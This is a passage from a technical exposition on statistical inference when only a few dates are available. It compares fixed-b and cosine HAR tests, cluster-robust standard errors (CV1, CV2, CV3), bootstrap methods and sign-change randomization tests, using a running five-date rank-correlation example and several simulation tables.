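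Coroneo and Iacone use a closely related method, the periodogram, which pairs a sine with a cosine at each frequency. With *m* frequencies, their statistic has 2*m* degrees of freedom. Statisticians call these methods and the fixed-*b* test "fixed-smoothing" methods. The *t*-test on averages of consecutive blocks takes a similar approach.

Using more lags or fewer cosines lets the estimate include longer-lasting correlation but also makes it noisier, which reduces the test's power. To balance these effects, Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, scored each choice by 0.9 times the square of its excess false rejections plus 0.1 times the square of its largest loss of power. They recommend a bandwidth of 1.3·√*T* with fixed-*b* thresholds, or 0.4·*T*^(2/3) cosines. For 200 observations, the bandwidth is 19, compared with 5 under the textbook rule.

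Lazarus and colleagues simulated a simple regression in which a test should reject a true null 5 percent of the time. The textbook method rejected it 11.4 percent of the time under moderate correlation and 18.0 percent under high correlation. Both tests they recommend substantially reduced the excess with little loss of power. They limit their advice to series in which the correlation between neighboring observations is at most about 0.7.

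### How well the repairs work

Shin and Schor (2026) put these tests into one software package and compared them. In *ForeComp*, they simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts whose loss differences stayed correlated for much longer than the forecast horizon. The table shows how often tests at the 5 percent level rejected the true null hypothesis of equal accuracy with 75 observations.

| Test | 1 period ahead | 12 periods ahead |
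|---|---|---|
| Unweighted variance, normal threshold | 4.7% | 16.0% |
| Same, with the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| Newey-West, usual bandwidth, normal threshold | 5.9% | 12.7% |
| Newey-West, larger bandwidth, normal threshold | 9.9% | 11.8% |
| Newey-West, larger bandwidth, fixed-*b* threshold | 4.4% | 5.2% |
| Cosine estimator | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| *t*-test on five blocks | 5.5% | 4.5% |

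The two rows with the larger bandwidth differ only in the threshold. Increasing the bandwidth without changing the threshold barely helped at the long horizon and made the test worse at the short one. A researcher who adds lags "to be safe" but keeps 1.96 may therefore get more false rejections.

The tests lost little power with the better thresholds in these simulations. Shin and Schor adjusted every test to reject a true null exactly 5 percent of the time. One period ahead, the fixed-*b* and cosine tests then detected a real difference in accuracy 12 to 13 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for Newey-West with the usual bandwidth. Seventy-five correlated observations were far too few to detect differences of this size reliably. With 1,000 observations, the fixed-*b* test detected the difference 81 percent of the time, but a *t*-test on two blocks did so only 19 percent of the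 time.

Coroneo and Iacone obtained similar results with 40 observations, the equivalent of ten years of quarterly data. With a bandwidth of 6, the Newey-West statistic rejected a true null 11 to 13 percent of the time using the normal threshold and 5 to 6 percent of the time using the fixed-*b* threshold. Setting the bandwidth equal to the sample size gave similarly accurate rejection rates but greatly reduced power.

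### Forty quarters of real forecasts

The choice of method can decide whether a result is significant, even with 40 observations. Shin and Schor compared professional forecasters' estimates of US output growth in the current quarter with a forecast of no change, from 2007 to 2016. The forecasters were more accurate on average. The difference was significant at the 5 percent level in the unweighted test (2.79), the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold version (2.76) and Newey-West with the usual bandwidth (2.24), but not in the fixed-*b* (2.26), cosine (1.83), periodogram (1.98) or five-block (2.15) tests.

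The fixed-*b* statistic of 2.26 is slightly larger than the Newey-West statistic of 2.24, but it falls short of its threshold of 2.64. Shin and Schor also repeated the fixed-*b* test with many bandwidths, and it rejected only at the three smallest. They recommend relying on the fixed-smoothing results when the methods disagree.

Coroneo and Iacone tested the same survey's forecasts of four economic variables over three decades. They concluded that part of the forecasters' apparent advantage over a no-change forecast was spurious, especially in the last decade. In a similar European survey with 44 observations, the forecasters were significantly better at the 10 percent level in three of six comparisons under the standard test. Only one of the three remained significant under the fixed-*b* test, and none did under the periodogram test.

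One of their examples shows why researchers wanted a correction. For current-quarter unemployment from 2007 to 2016, a test that ignored correlation between quarters gave a statistic of 2.83. But the loss differences in neighboring quarters had a correlation of 0.67, mostly because the no-change forecast kept making similar errors. Using Bartlett weights to account for this correlation lowered the statistic to 1.81. Forty observations were enough to detect a correlation this strong, and ignoring it would have made the evidence look much better than it was.

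### Back to five dates

The repairs do not resolve the problem in the running example. With one lag and five dates, the bandwidth is 2, so *b* is 0.4 and the fixed-*b* threshold is 3.18. The statistic is 4.17, which exceeds the threshold, so the test still rejects. It also rejects with zero, two, three or four lags. An analyst who checked every bandwidth, as Shin and Schor suggest, would conclude that the result was robust, but all five tests use the same five alternating scores.

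The recommended rules conflict when there are only five dates. Coroneo and Iacone's rules give one lag for the Bartlett test and one frequency for the periodogram test, while those of Lazarus and colleagues give two lags or one cosine.

| Method | Statistic | 5 percent threshold | Rejects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary *t*-test | 2.53 | 2.78 | No |
| Bartlett weights, one lag, fixed-*b* | 4.17 | 3.18 | Yes |
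| Bartlett weights, two lags, fixed-*b* | 3.83 | 3.78 | Yes |
| Periodogram, one frequency | 3.20 | 4.30 | No |
| One cosine | 3.06 | 12.71 | No |

The fixed-*b* thresholds are derived for samples that grow without limit, so they are inaccurate with only five dates. For independent, normal scores and no lags, the exact threshold from Student's *t* distribution is 3.10, but the fixed-*b* formula gives 2.57. With one lag, the exact threshold is about 3.83, but the formula gives 3.18, and a test that uses 3.18 rejects a true null 8 percent of the time.

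The one-lag test is hard to justify even with the exact threshold of 3.83, because that threshold assumes that the dates are independent. The statistic of 4.17 exceeds it, with an exact p-value of 0.040, so the analyst would reject. But if the analyst is willing to assume independence, there is no reason to estimate covariances, and the ordinary *t*-test, with its p-value of 0.065, has the most power of any unbiased test when the scores are normally distributed. If the analyst doubts that the dates are independent, the exact threshold no longer applies, and the standard error is likely to be much too small.

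The cosine and periodogram tests reject less often because they have only one or two degrees of freedom. Their thresholds are exact for independent, normal scores, even with five dates, but the tests miss most useful signals. Harvey and colleagues ran simulations with eight forecasts made one period ahead, in which one forecaster's errors had twelve times the variance of the other's. The ordinary test, adjusted to a true 10 percent level, detected this difference 71 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for the periodogram test with one frequency.

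For forecasts several periods ahead, that loss of power came with some protection against false rejections. With eight strongly correlated forecasts made six periods ahead, the one-frequency test rejected a true null 10 percent of the time, as intended, while the test with Bartlett weights did so 47 percent of the time. This is some of the best evidence for any of the repairs in a very short series, but it covers only correlation that lasts no longer than the forecast horizon. A boom that spans all the dates would not show up in the deviations from the average, whichever method the analyst used.

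### The case for Newey-West in longer series

Researchers who report Newey-West standard errors usually have far more than five dates and use the Newey-West errors to check the ordinary ones. This is reasonable if the series is long compared with how long the correlation lasts. With twenty yearly scores and the correlation of the technology boom, the true standard error is 1.8 times the typical ordinary estimate and 1.4 times the Newey-West estimate with two lags, so the correction removes only part of the understatement.

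Clark and McCracken (2011), in *Advances in Forecast Evaluation*, show that false rejections become less frequent as forecasts accumulate. They simulated eight-quarter-ahead forecasts from a small model and a larger one that contained it. A Newey-West test at the 10 percent level rejected a true null of equal accuracy 27 percent of the time with 20 forecasts and 14 percent of the time with 80. At a horizon of four quarters, a related test with Newey-West standard errors and 80 or more forecasts rejected close to 10 percent of the time in the simpler of their two designs.

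Clark and McCracken also found that tests with ordinary Newey-West standard errors usually rejected a true null about as often as intended when the threshold came from a bootstrap designed for their models instead of from the normal distribution. They recommend this combination for testing whether the larger model's extra variables have any predictive value at all. Their bootstrap simulates new data from an estimated forecasting model, so an analyst who has only five date-level scores can't use it.

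In Yılkı's test on 155 monthly cross-sections, the Newey-West correction hardly changed the *t* statistic. This is informative because a series that long could have revealed substantial correlation between neighboring months. With five yearly scores, a Newey-West standard error below the ordinary one is not evidence that the average is more precise. An analyst who wants to report both should decide in advance to rely on the larger one, which in the running example is the ordinary standard error of 0.0158.

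## Clustering standard errors by date

Many economists deal with common shocks by running one regression on all the cases and computing a standard error that allows any pattern of correlation within a cluster. MacKinnon (2026), in *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?*, reports that about half the papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2021 to 2025 mentioned clustered standard errors. If the analyst clusters by date and all dates carry equal weight, the result is the Fama-MacBeth standard error. The usual clustered standard error can be far too small when one date is much larger than the others.

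### From thousands of residuals to five numbers

The pooled regression is *y* = *a*ₜ + *b*·*x* + *u*, with a separate intercept for each date and one slope for all dates. Because of the intercepts, the analyst can measure the signal *x* as a deviation from its average at each date. Let *S*ₜ be the sum of *x*² over the units at date *t*, and *b*ₜ the slope from that date alone. The pooled slope is then a weighted average:

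*b* = the sum of *L*ₜ·*b*ₜ, where *L*ₜ = *S*ₜ / (the sum of *S*ₜ over all dates)

The weight *L*ₜ is the date's *leverage*, the share of the information about the slope that comes from that date. It rises with the number of units and the variance of the signal.

To estimate the variance of *b*, the analyst multiplies each unit's residual by its signal and adds up the products at each date. If *q*ₜ is that sum, the cluster-robust variance is

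*V* = (the sum of *q*ₜ²) / (the sum of *S*ₜ)²

Squaring *q*ₜ brings in the product of every pair of units at the same date, and so any correlation between them. The formula leaves out pairs from different dates because it assumes that they are uncorrelated. Since *q*ₜ equals *S*ₜ·(*b*ₜ − *b*), the variance simplifies to

*V* = the sum of *L*ₜ²·(*b*ₜ − *b*)²

Five dates therefore give five squared deviations, whether each date has 100 firms or 10,000. More firms make each *b*ₜ more precise but don't increase the number of deviations.

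### Equal dates

The most common version of the formula, known as CV1, multiplies *V* by *T*/(*T* − 1) and by (*n* − 1)/(*n* − *k*), where *n* is the total number of cases and *k* the number of coefficients. The second factor is close to 1 in a large dataset. If all dates have the same number of units and the same signal variance, every *L*ₜ is 1/*T*, and CV1 becomes

(the sum of (*b*ₜ − *b*)²) / [*T*·(*T* − 1)]

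This is the square of the Fama-MacBeth standard error. In the running example, the analyst can replace signals and returns with their ranks, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1 at each date. The slopes are then the five rank correlations. Their squared deviations from the mean sum to 0.0050. Dividing by 20 and taking the square root gives 0.0158, as before.

The cluster jackknife, which leaves out one date at a time, gives the same standard error. The squared distances of the five leave-one-out averages from 0.04 add up to 0.0003125. Multiplying this sum by (*T* − 1)/*T*, or 0.8, gives 0.00025, and the square root is again 0.0158.

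Clustering therefore gives the running example the same *t* statistic of 2.53. Most software compares it with Student's *t* distribution with *G* − 1 degrees of freedom, where *G* is the number of clusters, so the p-value is 0.065. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, object that the usual proof for this distribution rules out common shocks, because it requires correlation within clusters to fade as the clusters grow. With equal dates, the distribution is still exact if the slopes are independent and normal with equal variances, because the test is then Student's *t* test. As with the Fama-MacBeth method, this requires the common shocks to be roughly normal.

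### Clustering by firm instead

An analyst could instead cluster by firm, adding up each firm's products over the five dates and squaring those sums. This allows for lasting differences between firms but assumes that different firms are independent, even at the same date.

Clustering by firm leaves out the products of *different* firms at the same date, which account for almost all of the shocks' effect on the average slope in the common-shock model. In the earlier example of five dates with 1,000 firms each, the true standard error was 0.047. If nothing else persists from year to year, clustering by firm gives about 0.014, the same as treating all 5,000 cases as independent. Adding firms would shrink this estimate further but hardly change the true standard error. Bowles and colleagues clustered by stock in this way.

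In the running example, clustering by firm also happens to give a standard error of about 0.0158, but with 800 clusters the threshold is 1.96. The analyst is again testing the observed-average null, and the p-value is about 0.01.

The date intercepts don't solve the problem because they remove only a shock that moves all firms equally, such as a general rise in the market. MacKinnon and colleagues show in the guide that some correlation remains whenever firms respond to the shock with different strengths. In a signal test, this correlation biases the standard error if the signal is higher for firms that respond strongly.

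A compromise is to cluster by industry within each date, which turns five dates and twelve industries into 60 clusters. This is valid only if no shock affects several industries in a way related to the signal. The guide cites simulations in which clustering too finely led to serious over-rejection, which worsened as the clusters grew larger. Clustering too coarsely also caused some over-rejection and reduced power. A test can compare two levels of clustering, but with five dates it will often miss a real difference. The analyst would then choose the finer level and reject too often.

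### One large date

Suppose the first date in the running example has 4,000 firms instead of 800, and all five scores stay the same. The first date's leverage rises from 1/5 to 5/9, and each other date's leverage falls to 1/9. The pooled slope is now 0.058, much closer to the first date's 0.08.

The unequal weights also bias the variance estimate. The pooled slope *b* is fitted to the same dates, so the deviations *b*ₜ − *b* are smaller on average than the deviations from the true slope. With equal dates, this makes *V* average 80 percent of the true variance, and the factor *T*/(*T* − 1) corrects it exactly. With unequal dates, the large date pulls the pooled slope toward its own slope, which makes its deviation artificially small even though it has the most influence on the result.

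Two corrections, which Bell and McCaffrey introduced in 2002, enlarge the deviations of high-leverage dates. CV2 divides each *q*ₜ by √(1 − *L*ₜ). CV3 divides it by 1 − *L*ₜ and multiplies the resulting variance by (*T* − 1)/*T*, which is the cluster jackknife again. With equal dates, all three versions give 0.0158. With one large date, they disagree about whether the signal is significant:

| Method | Average | Standard error | *t* | p-value, 4 degrees of freedom |
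|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fama-MacBeth | 0.040 | 0.0158 | 2.53 | 0.065 |
| CV1 | 0.058 | 0.0169 | 3.43 | 0.027 |
| CV2 | 0.058 | 0.0207 | 2.79 | 0.049 |
| CV3 | 0.058 | 0.0263 | 2.19 | 0.093 |

The right version depends on why the slopes vary. If they vary only because of noise in individual firms, the large date's slope is more precise and should get its extra weight. If they vary only because of common shocks, all five slopes are equally variable, and the pooled slope's standard error is 34 percent larger than that of the simple average. The next table shows how the three versions perform in each case, with normally distributed slopes, an uninformative signal and the threshold of 2.78.

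| | CV1 | CV2 | CV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average variance estimate, firm noise only | 80% of truth | 100% | 140% |
| Average variance estimate, common shocks only | 46% | 66% | 102% |
| False rejections, firm noise only | 7.5% | 6.7% | 5.8% |
| False rejections, common shocks only | 12.3% | 9.9% | 7.8% |

Bruce Hansen (2025) proves in *Jackknife Standard Errors for Clustered Regression* that conventional clustered variances can have the worst possible bias, while a jackknife version is never biased downward. The first result can be seen in the formula for *V*. As one date's leverage approaches 1, the pooled slope approaches that date's slope, so the date's deviation shrinks to zero however noisy the date was. The jackknife guarantee does not cover CV3 with its factor of (*T* − 1)/*T*. If only the large date's slope varied, CV3 would average 85 percent of the true variance with the factor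 and 106 percent without it.

### Fewer degrees of freedom than dates

CV3 still rejects too often in the last table, although its variance estimate is not too small on average. The estimate depends mostly on the gap between the large date's slope and the average of the others. When that gap is small, the standard error is far too small. The t distribution with four degrees of freedom allows for the noise in a variance estimated from four equally weighted deviations, but this estimate is noisier.

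Adjusting the degrees of freedom addresses this. The analyst calculates how variable the variance estimate would be under a simple model of the errors, then chooses the degrees of freedom of the *t* distribution to match that variability. For CV2 with one large date and only firm-level noise, this gives 2.3 degrees of freedom instead of 4, which raises the 5 percent threshold to about 3.8 and the example's p-value from 0.049 to about 0.09. Hansen also proposed an adjustment, which *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) describes as giving a number between 1 and the number of clusters. According to MacKinnon, the best of these methods correct both the bias and the degrees of freedom.

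The *effective number of clusters* summarizes the imbalance more simply. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, include it in a software package for diagnosing clustered regressions. It is

*G*\* = *G* / (1 + *Γ*)

where *Γ* is the squared coefficient of variation (the variance divided by the squared mean) of the clusters' contributions to the variance of the slope. If units within a date are independent, these contributions are proportional to leverage, and *G*\* is 1 divided by the sum of the squared leverages. Five equal dates give 5, and the example with one large date gives 2.8. If common shocks make all five slopes equally variable, the contributions are proportional to squared leverage, and *G*\* is only 1.3. *Robust Standard Errors in Small Samples*, the documentation for another software package, uses an artificial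 dataset with ten clusters of 50 cases and one of 500. With independent units and an equally dispersed signal, its eleven clusters have an effective number of 3.6.

As a rough guide, MacKinnon and colleagues suggest that a cluster with twice the average leverage is probably not a concern, but one with five times the average probably is. The guide doesn't help with five dates, because five times the average would be a leverage of 1. In the example, the large date has 2.8 times the average leverage, which is enough to make CV1 reject 12 percent of the time.

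Rescaling the signal to the same standard deviation at each date can prevent part of the imbalance. Otherwise, a year in which the signal is twice as dispersed has the same leverage as a year with four times as many firms.

### No fixed number is enough

MacKinnon and colleagues argue in their guide that no fixed number of clusters guarantees reliable inference, though researchers sometimes treat 42 or 50 as enough. They report that CV1 can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favorable cases and unreliable with 200 or more in unfavorable ones. In one simulation they cite, half of all observations belonged to a single cluster. Adding more small clusters made the test worse, and with 201 clusters it rejected a true null close to 50 percent of the time.

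MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, compared the three versions in simulations, varying how unequal the cluster sizes were and running each case 400,000 times. Most of the simulated datasets had an average of 400 observations per cluster, an error correlation of 0.10 within clusters, and ten regressors. With 24 clusters, tests using CV1 rejected too often, and the problem generally grew as cluster sizes became more unequal. Tests using CV2 did better, and tests using CV3 rejected slightly less often than intended in most of these cases.

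The tests became more accurate only slowly as the number of clusters grew. With 84 moderately unequal clusters and a regressor that had some extreme values, tests at the 5 percent level rejected a true null 9.0 percent of the time with CV1, 7.2 percent with CV2 and 5.5 percent with CV3. Another design had 50 clusters based on where US companies are incorporated, and Delaware held 53 percent of the observations. Tests using CV1 and CV2 rejected far too often in that design, while those using CV3 over-rejected much less.

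In the leverage paper, MacKinnon and colleagues simulated 3,000 regression designs with 20 and 30 clusters, using 10,000 datasets for each design. With 20 clusters and nearly equal leverage, they estimated rejection rates of 5.8 percent for CV1 and 3.3 percent for CV3. As leverage became more uneven, the rate for CV1 rose steeply, while the estimated rate for CV3 never exceeded 10.5 percent. They also re-examined an experiment in 72 similarly sized retail markets in the Dominican Republic, which tested whether new competitors lowered prices. The p-value was 0.046 with CV1 and 0.11 with CV3. The effective number of markets was about 34, because leverage varied far more than size did.

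These simulations are strong evidence for preferring CV3 to CV1, but all of them use at least 12 clusters. For five dates, the exact calculations above are more relevant. With five equal dates and independent, normal slopes, the test has exactly the right size, so having few clusters does not by itself cause too many false rejections. It does reduce power, and it makes the size depend heavily on whether the dates are balanced and the slopes are normal. An analyst with unequal dates can avoid the imbalance by averaging the slopes with equal weights, which is the Fama-MacBeth method. Another option is the wild cluster bootstrap, which MacKinnon and colleagues recommend alongside CV3.

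### Correlated dates

Clustering by date allows any correlation within a date but assumes none between dates. MacKinnon calls this second assumption crucial because none of the methods in the survey is valid without it, even in large samples. A long technology boom violates it, so with equal dates, clustering by date understates the standard error exactly as much as the Fama-MacBeth formula does.

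Overlapping windows make the problem worse because they produce many clusters that look independent but aren't. Suppose the analyst uses the 60 monthly cutoffs with a one-year horizon, the ranking of firms never changes, and monthly returns are independent. Clustering by cutoff date then gives a standard error that is too small by a factor of about 3.7, and a test at the 5 percent level rejects a true null more than half the time.

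Grouping the cutoffs into five clusters of twelve consecutive months helps a great deal, but the clusters still aren't independent. The last window in one cluster shares eleven months with the first window in the next, and the averages of neighboring clusters have a correlation of about 0.25, so the standard error is still about 20 percent too small. Larger clusters would be less correlated, but there would be only two or three of them.

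### Clustering by date and firm

Two-way clustering allows for common shocks and lasting differences between firms at the same time. The analyst computes the variance three times and combines the results:

*V*(two-way) = *V*(date) + *V*(firm) − *V*(firm and date)

The last term treats every case as its own cluster. The analyst subtracts it because the first two terms both include each case's own variance.

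Clustering by both firm and date can fix the main weakness of the Fama-MacBeth method, which is that it understates standard errors when differences between firms last. In Petersen's simulations with such differences, the Fama-MacBeth estimate averaged less than half the true standard error of 0.051. The estimated variance in that design averages about 0.0006 when clustered by date, 0.0026 by firm and 0.0008 by case. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives a two-way variance of about 0.0024, or a standard error of 0.049.

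With five dates, *V*(date) still comes from five deviations, so the usual *t* distribution has only four degrees of freedom, however many firms there are. The method also assumes that different firms at different dates are uncorrelated. A technology boom violates this assumption if it links one software firm's return in 2021 to another's in 2022, and a lasting advantage shared by a whole industry violates it too.

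The subtraction can also make the variance negative, or positive but far too small. If the five slopes happen to be nearly identical, *V*(date) is close to zero, and the other two terms may almost cancel. Leaving out the subtracted term avoids this but can double the variance. In the running example, all three variances are about 0.00025, so the three-term formula gives a standard error of 0.0158 again. Without the subtraction, the standard error is 0.0224, and the p-value rises from 0.065 to 0.15.

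In *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024) propose computing the standard error with clustering by date, by firm and by both, and using the largest. They also replace each of the three variances with its jackknife version, and report that the combination is often surprisingly accurate in simulations. The proof that the jackknife version is valid relies on large samples, which five dates don't provide.

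The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of standard error. The leverage paper suggests using the degrees of freedom for whichever variance is largest. In the running example, the standard errors by date and by firm are almost identical. If the one by firm were slightly larger, this rule would lower the threshold from 2.78 to 1.96 and make the result significant. An analyst testing the long-run null should therefore keep four degrees of freedom even when the standard error by firm is the largest.

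## Bootstrap and sign-change p-values

A *t*-test takes its threshold from a theoretical distribution, and five scores are too few to check whether that distribution is the right one. Bootstrap methods build the comparison from the data instead. The analyst creates many artificial datasets by redrawing or altering parts of the real one, then compares the real average score with the average in each artificial dataset. The null hypothesis being tested depends on what the analyst redraws or alters. In the running example, different choices give p-values from 0.004 to 0.125.

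### Resampling firms

Many analysts would start by resampling firms. At each date, they draw 800 firms at random with replacement and compute the rank correlation for that sample. Across repeated draws, the average correlation over the five dates has a standard deviation of about 0.016, which gives a p-value of about 0.01.

Every artificial dataset contains the same five years, with the same oil prices and interest rates. The procedure therefore tests the observed-average null, as shuffling the signal within dates does. Drawing whole firms, each with its five-year history, would allow for lasting differences between firms but still hold the common shocks fixed.

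### Resampling dates

To let the shocks vary, the analyst has to resample whole dates. Each artificial dataset then consists of five draws with replacement from the five scores. The 5⁵, or 3,125, ordered draws produce only 126 distinct samples if order doesn't matter. *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2007) points out that the bootstrap distribution stays uneven when there are few clusters, however many draws the computer makes.

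The resampled averages have a standard deviation of √(0.0050/25), or 0.0141, which is 11 percent below the ordinary standard error of 0.0158. The bootstrap treats the five scores as the entire population, so it divides the squared deviations by five instead of four. Dividing the average by 0.0141 gives 2.83, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.005 under the normal distribution. If the scores are normally distributed and the signal has no information, a test of this kind at the 5 percent level rejects 15 percent of the time. Cameron and colleagues found a similar rate, 15.2 percent, in simulations with five clusters.

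Another common shortcut, the percentile method, skips the standard error and counts how many resampled averages fall at or below zero. In the running example, 6 of the 3,125 do. One of these resamples contains the −0.01 five times, and the other five contain it four times and the 0.02 once. Doubling that share to cover both directions gives a p-value of about 0.004.

This p-value is far too small. If the negative score had been 0.01 instead of −0.01, no resampled average could have been negative and the p-value would have been exactly zero. But a worthless signal with symmetric scores has the same sign at all five dates one time in 16.

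A better version, the *bootstrap-t*, allows for uncertainty about the spread. For each resample, the analyst subtracts 0.04 from the average and divides by that resample's own standard error, then compares the resulting *t* statistics with the observed one. Of the 3,125 resamples, 305 have a *t* statistic of at least 2.53 in absolute value, so the p-value is 0.098. Most of these (243) include neither of the two below-average dates, so they have a high average and a small spread. Five of the 305 repeat one date five times, so their standard error is zero and their *t* statistic is infinite. The same resamples give a p-value of 0.004 if the analyst holds the standard error fixed.

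When neighboring observations are correlated, researchers often resample blocks of consecutive observations to preserve the correlation. This works if each block is longer than the correlation lasts and the series contains many blocks. Five dates contain only four overlapping blocks of two, with averages of 0.05, 0.04, 0.025 and 0.02 in the example. If five dates count as two and a half independent blocks, the spread of these averages implies a standard error of 0.0075, less than half the ordinary one. As with Newey-West, the standard error is smaller because the scores happen to alternate. A block of five dates is the whole sample, so resampling it produces no variation.

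### Flipping signs

The sign-change test doesn't redraw the dates. Suppose the signal has no information and its scores are symmetric around zero, so that 0.08 was as likely as −0.08. Given the sizes of the five scores, every combination of plus and minus signs was then equally likely, and the analyst can list them all:

1. Compute the average score and ignore its sign.
2. List every pattern of plus and minus signs. With *q* dates there are 2^*q* patterns, so five dates give 32.
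3. For each pattern, multiply the scores by the signs and average them.
4. The p-value is the share of patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one. The real pattern is included.

Cai, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*, give a version that first multiplies each date's estimate by the square root of its number of units. This makes no difference in the running example because every date has 800 firms.

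The table lists the patterns by which scores are negative. Each row also includes the mirror image, in which every sign is reversed.

| Scores with a negative sign, by size | Average, ignoring its sign | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.044 | 2 |
| 0.01 (the real data) | 0.040 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.036 | 2 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.032 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 0.024 | 2 |
| The other 11 combinations | 0.020 or less | 22 |

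Four of the 32 patterns have an average of at least 0.040, so the p-value is 4/32, or 0.125. That is nearly twice the *t*-test's 0.065.

Some formulas count only patterns with a *strictly larger* average. *Wild Bootstrap Randomization Inference for Few Treated Clusters* (MacKinnon and Webb, 2018) uses such a formula for a closely related bootstrap. Excluding ties hardly matters with thousands of distinct patterns, but here, with five dates, it halves the p-value to 2/32, or 0.0625.

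The sign-change p-value should count ties with the observed statistic. *Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption* (Canay, Romano and Shaikh, 2016) shows that the p-value is then valid, meaning that a test at the 5 percent level rejects a true null hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time, and likewise for any other level. If ties are left out, the p-value is zero whenever all five scores have the same sign, which is how Qu and colleagues got a p-value of zero from three blocks of years. With five scores, a test at the 5 percent level would then reject a true null 6.25 percent of the time, and one at the 10 percent level 12.5 percent of the time.

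Replacing the average with the *t* statistic doesn't help. As Cai and colleagues prove, the two give identical p-values, because flipping signs leaves the sum of squared scores unchanged. If *m* is the average and *Q* the average squared score,

*t*² = (*q* − 1)·*m*² / (*Q* − *m*²)

With *Q* fixed, a larger average always means a larger *t*, so both rank the patterns in the same order.

An extreme score can change the *t*-test's p-value without changing the sign-change p-value. If the best year's score rises from 0.08 to 0.30, the *t*-test's p-value rises from 0.065 to 0.20, but the sign-change p-value stays at 0.125 because the only negative score is still the smallest in size.

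### The smallest possible p-value

Reversing every sign reverses the average but leaves its distance from zero unchanged. Lau (2025), in *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test*, notes that 2^*q* patterns therefore produce at most 2^(*q*−1) different values. Even when the real average is the largest possible, its mirror image ties with it. The smallest two-sided p-value is

2 / 2^*q* = 2^(1−*q*)

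| Dates | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

With five dates or fewer, the test can't reject at the 5 percent level, even if the signal predicted every firm's rank perfectly in every year. With six, it rejects only if all the scores have the same sign. With seven, it also rejects if one score has the opposite sign, provided that score is the smallest or second smallest in absolute value.

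With five dates, the smallest possible p-value in a one-sided sign-change test is 1/32, or 0.031, so the test can reject at the 5% level. In the running example, two of the 32 sign patterns have an average of at least +0.040, so the one-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. The one-sided *t*-test gave 0.032.

Canay, Romano and Shaikh describe a test that uses a random draw to make the false rejection rate exactly 5 percent. With five dates, all the scores have the same sign 6.25 percent of the time under the null, and the analyst would reject in a randomly chosen 80 percent of those cases. Two analysts with the same data could then reach opposite conclusions. Cai and colleagues recommend the version without the random draw because practitioners often prefer it.

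The same limit applies to confidence intervals. The analyst can subtract a hypothetical long-run average from each score, repeat the test, and keep every value that the test doesn't reject. Because a 5 percent test on five dates never rejects, the 95 percent interval covers every value. The p-value reaches its minimum only when the hypothetical value is below or above all five scores, so the range of the scores, from −0.01 to 0.08, is a 93.75 percent confidence interval. The *t*-test's 95 percent interval was similar, from −0.004 to 0.084, but it relies on the scores being normally distributed.

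### What symmetry requires

Canay, Romano and Shaikh's exact result requires independent scores, each distributed symmetrically around zero under the null hypothesis. The scores don't have to be normal, and their variances can differ in any way. In simulations with eight or 16 normal scores, half the scores were noisier than the rest. The sign-change test, with the lottery, rejected a true null 5 percent of the time at every variance ratio tested, whereas the *t*-test could reject far less often than intended. When the variances were equal, the *t*-test had slightly more power.

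If the scores are symmetric, the sign-change test also remains valid when some are extreme, whatever their variance, because it compares the observed scores only with versions that have the same magnitudes but different signs. A bootstrap with random signs has to reproduce the distribution of the test statistic. *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proves that it fails to do so when cluster totals have tails so heavy that their variance is infinite, even with an unlimited number of clusters.

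Skewness is more damaging. The earlier signal has an expected rank correlation of 0.04 in ordinary years and −0.16 in crisis years, and one year in five is a crisis. Its long-run average is zero, but its scores are not symmetric, because scores near −0.16 occur regularly and scores near +0.16 almost never do. With 800 firms at each date, a score is positive about 70 percent of the time, so five scores are all positive about one time in six. The two-sided p-value is then 0.0625, and a test at the 10 percent level rejects. In all, the test rejects the true null of a zero average about 17 percent of the time, compared with 6.25 percent if the scores were symmetric. With six dates, the smallest number at which the test can reject at the 5 percent level, it does so about 12 percent of the time instead of 3.1 percent.

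Canay, Romano and Shaikh use the central limit theorem to justify approximate symmetry. As with the *t*-test, this justification doesn't cover common shocks, so the analyst needs a reason to believe that the shocks themselves are roughly symmetric.

Correlation between dates also invalidates the test. With the correlation in the technology-boom example, five normally distributed scores all have the same sign about one time in five, instead of the one in 16 expected if they were independent.

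### The wild cluster bootstrap

Economists more often flip signs inside a regression, using the *wild cluster bootstrap*. It keeps the signal values and alters the outcomes. The usual version is "restricted", meaning that it builds the artificial data from a regression in which the null hypothesis is true:

1. Regress the outcomes on the signal, and compute the slope's *t* statistic with clustering by date.
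2. Repeat the regression with the slope fixed at zero, and keep the fitted values and residuals.
3. For each date, draw +1 or −1 with equal probability and multiply all of that date's residuals by it. Add the results to the fitted values to get artificial outcomes.
4. Run the first regression on the artificial outcomes and compute the *t* statistic.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, or once for every sign pattern. The p-value is the share of artificial *t* statistics at least as far from zero as the real one.

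All residuals at a date receive the same sign, so any correlation between firms at that date survives.

In the running example, this procedure reduces to the sign-change test. The regression has an intercept for each date. With the slope fixed at zero, each fitted value is the date's average outcome, and the residuals are deviations from it. If *g*ₜ is the sign drawn for date *t*, multiplying those deviations by *g*ₜ turns the date's own slope *b*ₜ into *g*ₜ·*b*ₜ. The pooled slope becomes

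the sum of *L*ₜ·*g*ₜ·*b*ₜ

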